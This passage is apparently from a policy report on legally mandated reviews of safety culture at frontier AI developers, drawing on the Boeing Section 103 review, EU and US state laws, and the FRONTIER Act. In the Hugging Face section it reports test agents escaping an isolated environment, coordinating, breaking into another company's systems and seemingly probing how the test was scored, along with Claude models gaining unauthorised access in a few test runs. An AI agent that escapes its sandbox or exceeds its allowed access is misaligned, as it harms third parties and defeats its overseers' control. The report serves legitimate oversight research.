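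A developer that hasn't signed the code can show compliance in another way, so the AI Office would find it harder to insist on Measure 8.3. Even for a developer that has signed, adherence to the code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, according to the code's objectives.

### Inspectors who can question staff

In July 2026, the EU gave the AI Office much stronger powers over certain AI systems (products built on models). The amendments, published on EUR-Lex, cover systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, among others. A chatbot that OpenAI builds on its own model could qualify.

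For these systems, officials can enter a company's premises in the EU, examine and copy its records, and seal offices during an inspection. They can also ask staff for oral explanations and record the answers, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75a*. The AI Office may appoint independent auditors to help it. If a company refuses an inspection, the AI Office can impose a penalty of up to 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay.

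On paper, these powers are stronger than Section 103, which set no penalty for refusing to cooperate, but they are poorly suited to a culture review. Officials can question staff only about matters related to the inspection's stated purpose. The powers also concern the rules for systems, and the risk-culture measure belongs to the separate rules for models. Finally, the right of entry applies only within the EU, and the largest American developers do much of their research in the United States.

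The separation isn't perfect. The AI Office may use what it collects "only for the purpose of this Regulation", which also includes the rules for models. If an employee told inspectors about pressure to skip a safety check on a chatbot, the AI Office could argue that it may follow up with an Article 91 request about the model. A developer would probably contest that in court.

### Audits in Illinois, disclosure in California and New York

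Three American states have passed similar laws on frontier AI: first California's SB 53, then New York's RAISE Act, and then Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which the governor signed on 6 July 2026. The Illinois act closely follows the definitions and structure of the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI has endorsed this shared model as the basis of a de facto national standard.

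SB 53 relies on disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, including its use of outside assessors, but the law doesn't require it to hire any. The developer must also give employees a way to report dangers anonymously inside the company, and send anyone who makes a report a monthly update on the investigation. That addresses one of the main complaints at Boeing, where employees often heard nothing after making a report, but California can't send anyone to ask employees whether they trust the channel.

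New York's amended law has much the same duties. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, she announced that it would also create an office in the state's financial regulator to assess large developers and report every year. That office could become an informed critic, but neither New York nor California requires an outside audit. Illinois does, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies this as the significant step beyond the other states' laws.

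The Illinois duty applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the preceding year, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, and from 1 January 2028 each of these developers must hire a qualified third party every year to audit its compliance with its own framework. According to a summary by Carahsoft, a technology supplier to governments, the auditor may not have a financial interest in the developer. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, and send them to the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general.

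The audit should test whether a developer follows its written procedures. The law firm Cooley (2026) writes that developers will have to demonstrate that their risk processes are "actually operating as intended". If a framework requires a safety team to approve every release, an auditor can check whether the team approved each of the year's releases before it went out.

Whether the audit covers safety culture depends on what the developer has promised. In the example, the auditor might find all the approvals in order without learning that the team's leader had been told to stop raising objections. Boeing's safety management system also met the relevant standards while many employees knew little about it. If the framework instead promised that staff could object without harm to their careers, the auditor could test that promise. A cautious developer therefore has a reason to leave such promises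 out. The auditor must also get access to all necessary materials, according to DLA Piper (2026), but "materials" may not include people, so the auditor may need the developer's cooperation to interview engineers.

Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The $3 million maximum is about what the FAA fined Boeing after the door plug accident, and at most 0.6% of the revenue of any developer large enough to need an audit. The law also gives employees confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protection, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, so an employee who knows that an audit missed a problem can report it.

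Two California bills proposed other kinds of outside checks, but neither draft would have let the state order a review of a particular company. SB 813, as drafted in 2025, would have let the state designate private bodies to certify developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have created a public register of AI auditors and rules for their conduct.

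| Law or bill | Who can order an outside review | Trigger | Does it reach culture? | Can reviewers interview staff? | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for models | The AI Office, which may test a model; the Commission may appoint experts to do it | Insufficient information about compliance, or a systemic risk | Through documents only, mainly if the developer signed the code of practice | No express power | No duty to publish the results |
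| EU AI Act, rules for certain systems | The AI Office, which may inspect and appoint auditors | Supervision of those systems; a formal investigation needs reasonable suspicion of a breach | Only where it bears on the rules for systems | Yes, on the subject of the inspection | No duty to publish the inspection's findings |
| Illinois SB 315 | The law itself; the developer hires the auditor | Every year from 2028 | Only as far as the developer's framework does | Unclear | A summary and a redacted report |
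| California SB 53 | Nobody | None | Reporting channels, but no outside review of them | No | The framework and reports on new models |
| New York RAISE Act | Nobody can order an outside audit | None | Mainly through what developers disclose | No express power | Developers' safety disclosures |
| California SB 813 (2025 draft) | Nobody; developers could seek certification | The developer's choice | Would depend on the certifier's standards | Would depend on the certifier's terms | Not a review of a named company's culture |
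| California AB 1405 (2025 draft) | Nobody | None | No | No | A register of auditors |

### Federal proposals and the White House accord

Two members of Congress from different parties have released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper reports that it would require large frontier developers to hire auditors that the federal government licenses and oversees. Members of Congress circulate discussion drafts for comment before they introduce a bill, so the proposal was still at a very early stage in July 2026. Virginia has enacted a law, SB 384, that requires state officials to study whether a similar system would work.

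An earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. Neither an auditor hired by the developer nor a government test of a model would do the job of the NTSB, which investigates after something has gone wrong. Bills that Congress hasn't passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

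The broadest federal power over a company's management comes from Section 6(b) of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which long predates frontier AI. It lets the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, order companies to file written answers about their organisation, conduct, practices and management. The FTC could in principle ask a developer how many employees objected to a test and what their managers did about it, and it could publish much of what it learned. But the company's lawyers would draft the answers, so the FTC could learn what the company's procedures are much more easily than whether people are afraid to use them.

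The most recent federal measure, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, is not a law. President Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) describes commitments to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. An auditor with a broad brief could examine a company's safety culture, and the board committee might want to know what the auditor found.

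But Congress didn't pass the accord, and it gives no agency the right to enter a company or read its records. A signatory that dismisses its auditor breaks no statute. In that respect the accord resembles Boeing's safety management system while it was still voluntary. The FTC might be able to treat a broken public promise as deception, but it would have to prove that the company misled consumers, and that is very different from making the company undergo a review.

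### When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

One incident shows how these powers work in practice. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that can take a series of actions on their own. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but they reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*.

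Anthropic then checked more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had gained access to other organisations' systems. That is about one in 47,000 runs, which suggests such failures were rare. But nobody noticed them until Anthropic went back to look, and a reviewer of its culture would want to know why.

For OpenAI, a reviewer would start by asking the people who designed and approved the test whether anyone had warned that the isolated environment might fail, whether that person knew where to report the concern, and whether the schedule influenced the response. The NTSB could answer some of the same questions about Boeing after the door plug accident. Nobody has published comparable evidence about OpenAI, and an isolated environment can fail because of a technical flaw that no one suspected, so the incident doesn't show whether OpenAI's safety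 culture was good or bad.

#### The companies' own inquiries

OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August 2026, and two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, published reports the same day. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored.

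METR evidently had good access to evidence about the agents, since it could hardly have counted the messages without detailed records from OpenAI. But no law required OpenAI to admit METR, so OpenAI could decide what to share. METR's report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), examines how the agents behaved. Investigating how OpenAI's managers behaved would have required different evidence, such as interviews and records of earlier complaints.

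#### The European Commission's questions

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their incidents before the public heard of them, officials said in TVN24's *OpenAI i Anthropic muszą złożyć wyjaśnienia*. At the end of August, the AI Office sent leading developers its first formal requests for information, covering security, outside evaluations of models and the monitoring of models already on the market. The AI Office is also building its own secure test environments so that it won't have to rely on developers' accounts, as etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports.

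On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents had occurred, which models were involved and whether any had happened in Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission was asking because it lacked an overall picture despite the companies' incident reports, and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

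These questions are sensible after an accident, but they concern events and models. The Commission could also have asked for staff surveys or records of internal complaints, and it may still do so. It hasn't publicly said that it has asked for either.

There is also a dispute about whether the Act covers the incident. The Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think the exemption applies here. A Commission official told reporters that the Act applies if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. By October the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a fine.

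The AI Office may not need to win that argument to ask about culture. OpenAI has signed the code and already sells other models in Europe, so the AI Office can ask how the company promotes a healthy risk culture for those models. The employees who ran the July test may well work on them too.

#### Inquiries in the United States

Axios's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported in September that Hawley had opened an inquiry into OpenAI. Congressional committees have broad powers to investigate and can subpoena documents and witnesses. A Senate inquiry could go much further than METR or the AI Office has, and examine culture as the House investigation of the 737 MAX did. But it would depend on the committee's willingness to pursue it, and a change of chair could end it.

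The FTC is also investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, an official confirmed to Reuters (*FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the incident, so it doesn't count as a response to the incident. Virkkunen said several US states were also investigating. None of these bodies has published findings on how OpenAI's employees raise concerns or how their managers respond.

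#### What Section 103 would have added

If Section 103 had applied to OpenAI as it did to Boeing, the reviewers could have gone into its offices, read unredacted files and interviewed the people who ran the test, without an invitation or a suspected breach of the law. The public would have received their report within days of the regulator receiving it. At present these elements are split among different bodies. METR published its findings but relied on OpenAI for access, and the AI Office can compel answers but doesn't have to publish them. Senators can compel testimony but have no duty to complete an inquiry.

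The laws do protect employees who come forward on their own, which helps most when someone is already worried enough to risk a complaint. The Boeing panel interviewed people who hadn't complained to anyone, some of whom explained why.

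## What would a law modelled on the Boeing review need for AI developers?

Congress ordered the review of Boeing after two crashes had killed 346 people. Lawmakers could also wait for a disaster before ordering a review of AI developers, or they could pass a law in advance that says what would trigger one. The law could require a regulator to start a review after a certain kind of incident, leave the decision to the regulator, or require a review every few years.

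### Four ways to start a review

Waiting for a disaster before legislating delays the review. Section 103 became law 658 days after the second crash, and the panel's report came out more than three years later, so the public waited almost five years for it. After a disaster, legislators do know roughly what went wrong and can grant powers that a company might otherwise defeat by lobbying. But the resulting Act covers only the company that failed first, and misses any rival that has a worse safety culture but has been luckier.

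A standing duty to review a developer after a defined incident would save the time Congress spends on legislation. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that members of both parties introduced in the House in July 2026, has a definition that such a duty could borrow. Under Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a "critical safety incident" is any of the following:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them;
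- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Developers would have to report such incidents, but the bill doesn't attach a culture review to them. Attaching one would give developers a reason to conceal incidents. Suppose a review would cost a developer $20 million in staff time, legal fees and lost customers, and a concealed incident has a one in five chance of coming out. Concealment would then cost less on average unless the penalty exceeded $100 million, since a one in five chance of a $100 million penalty costs $20 million on average. The bill would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, so the maximum fine for one violation would take 100 days to reach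 $100 million.

The law would also need to define "loss of control," which could cover a model that briefly ignores an instruction or one that copies itself to another company's servers. A broad definition would produce false alarms, while a narrow one would let the developer's lawyers argue that nothing reportable happened.

A regulator with discretion could act within days on a resignation or a string of small failures that no definition covers, but it could also do nothing. In June 2025 the NTSB asked the FAA for a second panel on Boeing's culture, and no formal reply is publicly known. An official could also order a review of a developer because it has annoyed the government. Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons for starting or refusing a review would make it harder to ignore warning signs or to retaliate.

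If reviews happen at a fixed interval, nobody has to be persuaded to order one, and developers have no new reason to hide an incident. However, most reviews will examine companies where nothing has gone wrong, and staff may come to treat them as routine.

| Trigger | Delay | Political control | False alarms | Incentive to hide incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-off Act after a disaster | Years | High: Congress chooses the company and the powers | Few | Weak, because the disaster is already public |
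| Duty after a defined incident | Weeks, once someone reports it | Low, apart from disputes over the definition | Depends on the definition | Strong |
| Regulator's discretion | Days, or never | High: officials choose the company | Depends on the official | Moderate |
| Fixed interval | Up to the length of the interval | Low | Many reviews of healthy companies | None added |

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends combining the two triggers that depend least on politicians. Auditors would periodically assess in depth things that change slowly, such as governance and safety culture, and would also respond to serious incidents and major releases. The combination weakens the incentive to hide incidents, because a developer that reports one only brings forward a review it would have faced anyway.

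### Few proposals concern culture

Brundage and colleagues have published the most developed proposal for outside assessment of AI companies. They want auditors to study the company as a whole, including its culture and how it makes safety decisions. They define four levels of assurance. At the lowest level, an audit takes a few weeks or months and mainly examines one system. At the second level, it takes at least several months and includes interviews with safety, security, policy and product staff. The top two levels would involve years of continuous oversight and are not yet feasible.

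Brundage and colleagues cite Boeing's 2016 survey, in which 29% of respondents feared consequences for reporting safety concerns, as evidence of what happens when a company certifies its own products. They conclude from this that auditors must be independent. They also argue that private auditors should do the work under public oversight, because governments can't match private salaries. This second argument is weaker, because auditors paid by developers would have some of the conflict of interest that Boeing's unit members had. They acknowledge this danger and call for research into other ways to pay auditors, such as a levy on the industry.

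In January 2026 they knew of no explicit third-party assessment of a frontier AI company's safety culture. Some outside ratings come close, but they are based largely on what companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 companies on their leaders' attitude to risk, their risk culture and their "speak-up culture". The combined culture scores ranged from 3% to 63%. On speak-up culture, two companies scored 90% and six scored 0%. Boeing would probably have done well on such a test, since it had a written policy, a reporting portal and a slogan about speaking up. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) also considers governance. It gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failing grades.

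Two older proposals use aviation for other purposes. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020) cites the ODA programme as a warning about self-regulation, noting that in 2014 the FAA oversaw only 4% of the supply-chain personnel who did certification work on its behalf. *Certified Safe* (2024) draws on the FAA's approval of factories to propose that AI developers need a regulator's permission as they develop a model.

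The FRONTIER Act is the closest a bill has come to such a law. It grew out of the draft Great American AI Act, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to assess, among other things, their governance policies and practices. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office says these verifiers could see unredacted materials and records at any time, but it lists no right to interview staff. A verifier could ask how a developer decides on releases, but would not have to ask whether anyone is afraid to object.

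CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported that OpenAI has endorsed the bill's plan for independent audits. In September 2026 the bill was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*. If it passes, states could no longer impose new duties on third-party auditing of catastrophic risk, so a mandatory culture review would probably have to come from Congress.

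Searches found no published proposal for a law that would send a panel into an AI company to review its safety culture, as Section 103 did at Boeing.

### A draft adapted from Section 103

The table compares the main elements of Section 103 with a possible version for AI developers. In the right-hand column, the size thresholds come from the FRONTIER Act and the other figures are illustrative.

| Element | Section 103 | A version for AI developers |
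|---|---|---|
| Companies | ODA holders that design and produce airliners, which means Boeing | Frontier developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years |
| Trigger | The Act itself, once | Every two years, and after a critical safety incident |
| Yardstick | ICAO's manual | Questions set by law, the developer's own promises, and one staff survey for all developers |
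| Members | 24, many from Boeing's customers and suppliers or the FAA | 12 from a standing roster, none with a job or shares at a developer |
| Votes | 10 for a finding, 18 for a recommendation, 13 for each use of the access powers | 5 for a finding, 8 for a recommendation, 4 for an interview or a document |
| Access | Premises, unredacted records, employees | The same, plus contractors and former staff, but no model weights |
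| Deadline | 270 days from the first meeting | 120 days from the trigger |
| Publication | Within 5 days, with dissents | The same, with survey results and response rates |
| Consequences | The FAA may limit, suspend or terminate the ODA | A public reply to each recommendation, enforceable corrections, and a return visit after a year |

#### Companies and yardstick

A threshold based on money would probably cover only a handful of companies, and would exempt start-ups small enough for all their staff to work in one room. It would also miss a small developer that built a dangerous model cheaply. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. A law requiring culture reviews should let the regulator do both, because the cost of AI development may fall.

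A standard for judging safety culture would be harder to provide. ICAO had already published a manual when Congress wrote Section 103, and Boeing had adopted the same model of safety culture as the panel. AI developers have no agreed equivalent. Measure 8.3 of the EU's code of practice is a start, but it is voluntary and brief. The FRONTIER Act would have each verifier propose its own benchmarks and methods for a federal official to approve. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, prefers this to putting detailed technical standards into law, because good practice changes. His argument is sound for testing models but weaker for culture, because much of what the panel asked Boeing's employees would still make sense in 20 years.

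A law could simply list such questions:

- Who can delay a training run or a release, and when did someone last do it?
- Who sets the pay of the people who test models for dangerous abilities?
- What happened to the last ten safety objections that staff raised?
- Can staff name the channel for reporting a concern, and do they trust it?

The reviewers could then compare the answers with the developer's published promises, as the panel did with Boeing's policies. Using the same survey at every developer would add the baseline figures that the panel never published. The survey should have no pass mark, at least at first, because nobody knows what a normal result is at an AI company.

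#### Members and votes

The Section 103 panel could draw its members from a mature industry with unions and experienced safety managers. Most researchers at the leading AI developers have no union to nominate a panel member, and the people with the most relevant experience often work for a direct competitor of the company under review. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR, one such evaluator, had between 21 and 50 staff.

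A culture panel needs fewer AI experts than a programme of model tests does, because someone who has investigated a hospital or a nuclear plant already knows how to find out whether junior employees dare to contradict their managers. The panel of 12 could have three such investigators, three people who test AI systems, two former employees of frontier developers, two government scientists, a lawyer, and a representative of organisations that depend on AI models. The former employees would partly make up for the lack of unions. They would first have to sell any shares in the developers, because owning them would give them a reason to protect the share price.

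A finding would need five of 12 votes, the same proportion that Section 103 required. A recommendation would need two thirds of the votes instead of three quarters, so five members would have to oppose or abstain to block one, and no single group has that many. The bigger change is to access, since any four members could pursue a lead, which required a majority on the Boeing panel.

#### Access and time

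Brundage and colleagues list evidence that would suit a culture review, including board minutes, approval emails, escalation threads and informal conversations with employees. The panel should choose interviewees at random from a staff list, which would avoid the doubt about who selected the interviewees at Boeing. The law would have to release current and former staff, and contractors, from any confidentiality agreement when they speak to the panel.

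The panel wouldn't need the model's weights, so the review would avoid the worst security risk, which is that someone steals the weights and runs the model without the developer's safeguards.

The Boeing review's timescale is the part least suited to AI. Brundage and colleagues count a model as frontier only while its performance is within a year of the best. By that definition, a model that led the field when Congress ordered a review would almost certainly no longer be frontier when the report arrived 1,156 days later. A report on culture could still be relevant then, because the same managers and habits shape the next model. But a company that grows and reorganises quickly may have changed a lot after three years.

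Much of the delay is avoidable. If the government cleared a roster of members in advance, it could appoint a panel in 14 days. If the interviews then took 11 weeks, as they did at Boeing, 29 of the 120 days would remain for writing. That is tight but feasible if other members study the documents and survey while the interviews continue.

#### What a regulator could take away

The FAA could withdraw Boeing's permission to certify its own work. A US AI developer generally needs no federal permission to train or release a model, so the government has no similar permission to withdraw. The approval system in *Certified Safe* would create one, but Congress would first have to set up a licensing regime.

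The FRONTIER Act would instead let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional suspension could last up to 45 days, and a final order up to 90 days, which the Secretary could renew after a new finding. Suspension might stop a dangerous release, but it doesn't suit a finding that managers punish dissent through pay, because such a problem may be serious for years without being imminent.

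The consequences therefore need to be less severe than losing an ODA, and easier to use. A developer could have 60 days to accept each recommendation publicly or explain its refusal. The regulator could then order specific corrections, such as taking decisions about safety testers' pay away from the product division, and impose daily fines if the developer ignores the order. The government could also refuse to buy from a developer that hasn't complied.

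#### Where the comparison holds

AI developers test their own products, so the testers depend on the developer for their pay. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to meet a release date by narrowing the scope of their work or approving a system too early. A Boeing engineer who refuses to sign for a delivery would face similar pressure.

The AI tester has less legal protection than Boeing's unit members, because she represents only her employer and the law against interfering with them doesn't cover her. A manager who tells her to drop a test may break no law, as long as the company's public statements remain true. A legislature therefore has much the same reason to look at culture at AI developers, but a weaker legal basis for entering their premises.

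### Legal limits in the United States

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. Boeing was in a poor position to object to inspection because a company must cooperate with the FAA's oversight as a condition of holding an ODA, whereas an AI developer has accepted no such condition.

The leading case is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down a city ordinance that let police inspect hotel registers on demand. An owner who refused risked six months in prison and a $1,000 fine. According to Justia's *Searches and Inspections in Noncriminal Cases*, the Court held that a neutral decision maker must be able to review such a demand before the owner faces penalties. A law that fined AI developers for refusing to give a panel access would need this safeguard, for example ten days to challenge a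 demand before a judge.

The Court applies a more relaxed standard to "closely regulated" industries. It has recognised only a few such industries, and hotels are not among them (Inside Privacy). Lower courts have extended the exception to barbershops, dog breeders and taxidermists, according to the Institute for Justice, which campaigns against warrantless inspections. The Tenth Circuit (2024), a federal appeals court, considered a Kansas law that requires certain businesses to admit an inspector within 30 minutes. It told the trial court to decide whether the business that sued was closely regulated and, if so, whether warrantless inspections were reasonable.

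Frontier AI had almost no rules of its own until recently, so a court might well refuse to apply the exception for closely regulated industries. A careful law would not rely on that exception and could instead let the panel apply for an administrative warrant, which judges generally issue on a lower standard than a criminal one. Inside Privacy reported that in May 2025 a federal court in Texas refused to issue such a warrant for an immigration raid on a workplace because the government needed to meet the criminal standard. The panel should therefore stay separate from any criminal investigation.

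A fixed interval would help too, since the Court also faulted the Los Angeles scheme for lacking safeguards on how often and how consistently police used it. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Wheely USA Inc. v. New York Second Circuit* argues for a further limit, under which an administrative search is reasonable only if it has a clear connection to the government's interest. Records of staff complaints about safety would probably pass that test, but customers' conversations with a chatbot probably wouldn't, and the law should exclude them. Hans (2018), in *Curing Administrative Search Decay*, observed that regulators were collecting more and more data about individuals from technology companies.

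#### Trade secrets and single companies

Trade secrets can count as property under the Constitution, so a government that publishes them may owe compensation. The confidentiality rules in Section 103 would transfer to AI, but members shouldn't have to sign a second agreement with the developer. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive records only to some of the auditors, on the company's premises and under strict terms.

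A law aimed at one company could also be challenged as a bill of attainder, which is a law that punishes a particular person or group without a trial. The Constitution forbids these, but a law can single someone out without punishing them. In 1977 the Supreme Court upheld an Act that named Richard Nixon and took control of his presidential papers. An order to undergo a review and answer its findings doesn't look much like punishment, though a law that named one developer and banned its models would be easier to challenge. The draft avoids most of this risk because it covers every developer above the threshold.

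### Objections

A reviewer can examine a company's safety culture without claiming to measure it, for example by establishing whether a junior researcher has ever stopped a release and what happened to her afterwards. Some critics doubt that a law can deal with culture at all. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns that a safety culture "is not an instrument to be deployed", and that its elements don't reduce risk by predictable amounts. On this view, culture works by making certain actions possible, such as a junior pilot overriding a senior one. That is a good reason not to give companies a culture score or fine them for a low one, especially as managers would then press staff to give positive answers, but it is a weaker reason to leave culture out of the law.

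Capture is a more serious danger, because the industry employs so many of the experts. Tech Policy Press argues that enforcement is lacking if the only people who can audit AI systems work for the regulated companies. It adds that the federal government's testing centre relies on voluntary agreements and calls itself industry's "primary point of contact". A commentary in Fortune (2026) compares the FRONTIER Act's verifiers with public companies' financial auditors. But companies pay those auditors too, and Brundage and colleagues say that financial auditing turned into rubber-stamping before the 2008 financial crisis.

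The best protection is to let the government choose the panel, pay it from a levy on all developers, and recruit many of its members from other industries. Another useful idea, from the FRONTIER Act, is that a verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the weakness and recommended an adequate correction. This would give verifiers a selfish reason to record the problems they find. The Boeing panel is mildly reassuring, since it criticised Boeing even though it included the company's customers and suppliers.

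Companies will certainly prepare their staff for interviews. Boeing's lawyers briefed some employees before theirs, and a developer that expects a review every two years has more time to prepare. Questions about real events are harder to rehearse than questions about values, since anyone can learn to say that safety comes first. If 30 randomly chosen engineers each describe the last time a safety concern changed a schedule, the panel can check their accounts against the release records. Former staff will not have been briefed, and the anonymous survey reaches people the lawyers never met.

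The last objection is that product tests matter more than a review of safety culture. Unlike an interview, a test can show directly that a model will help someone build a weapon. Developers already accept some outside testing. OpenAI says it has supported independent evaluations of early versions of its models since GPT-4. If a government could do only one kind of check before a particular release, it should test the model.

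But people inside the company decide which model the testers see, how long they have and what happens to a bad result. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can correctly find that a flagship product is well controlled but miss a riskier model that the company uses only internally. An outside tester may never learn that the riskier model exists, but an employee who works with it every day could tell a reviewer about it, if she trusts that she won't lose her job for doing so.
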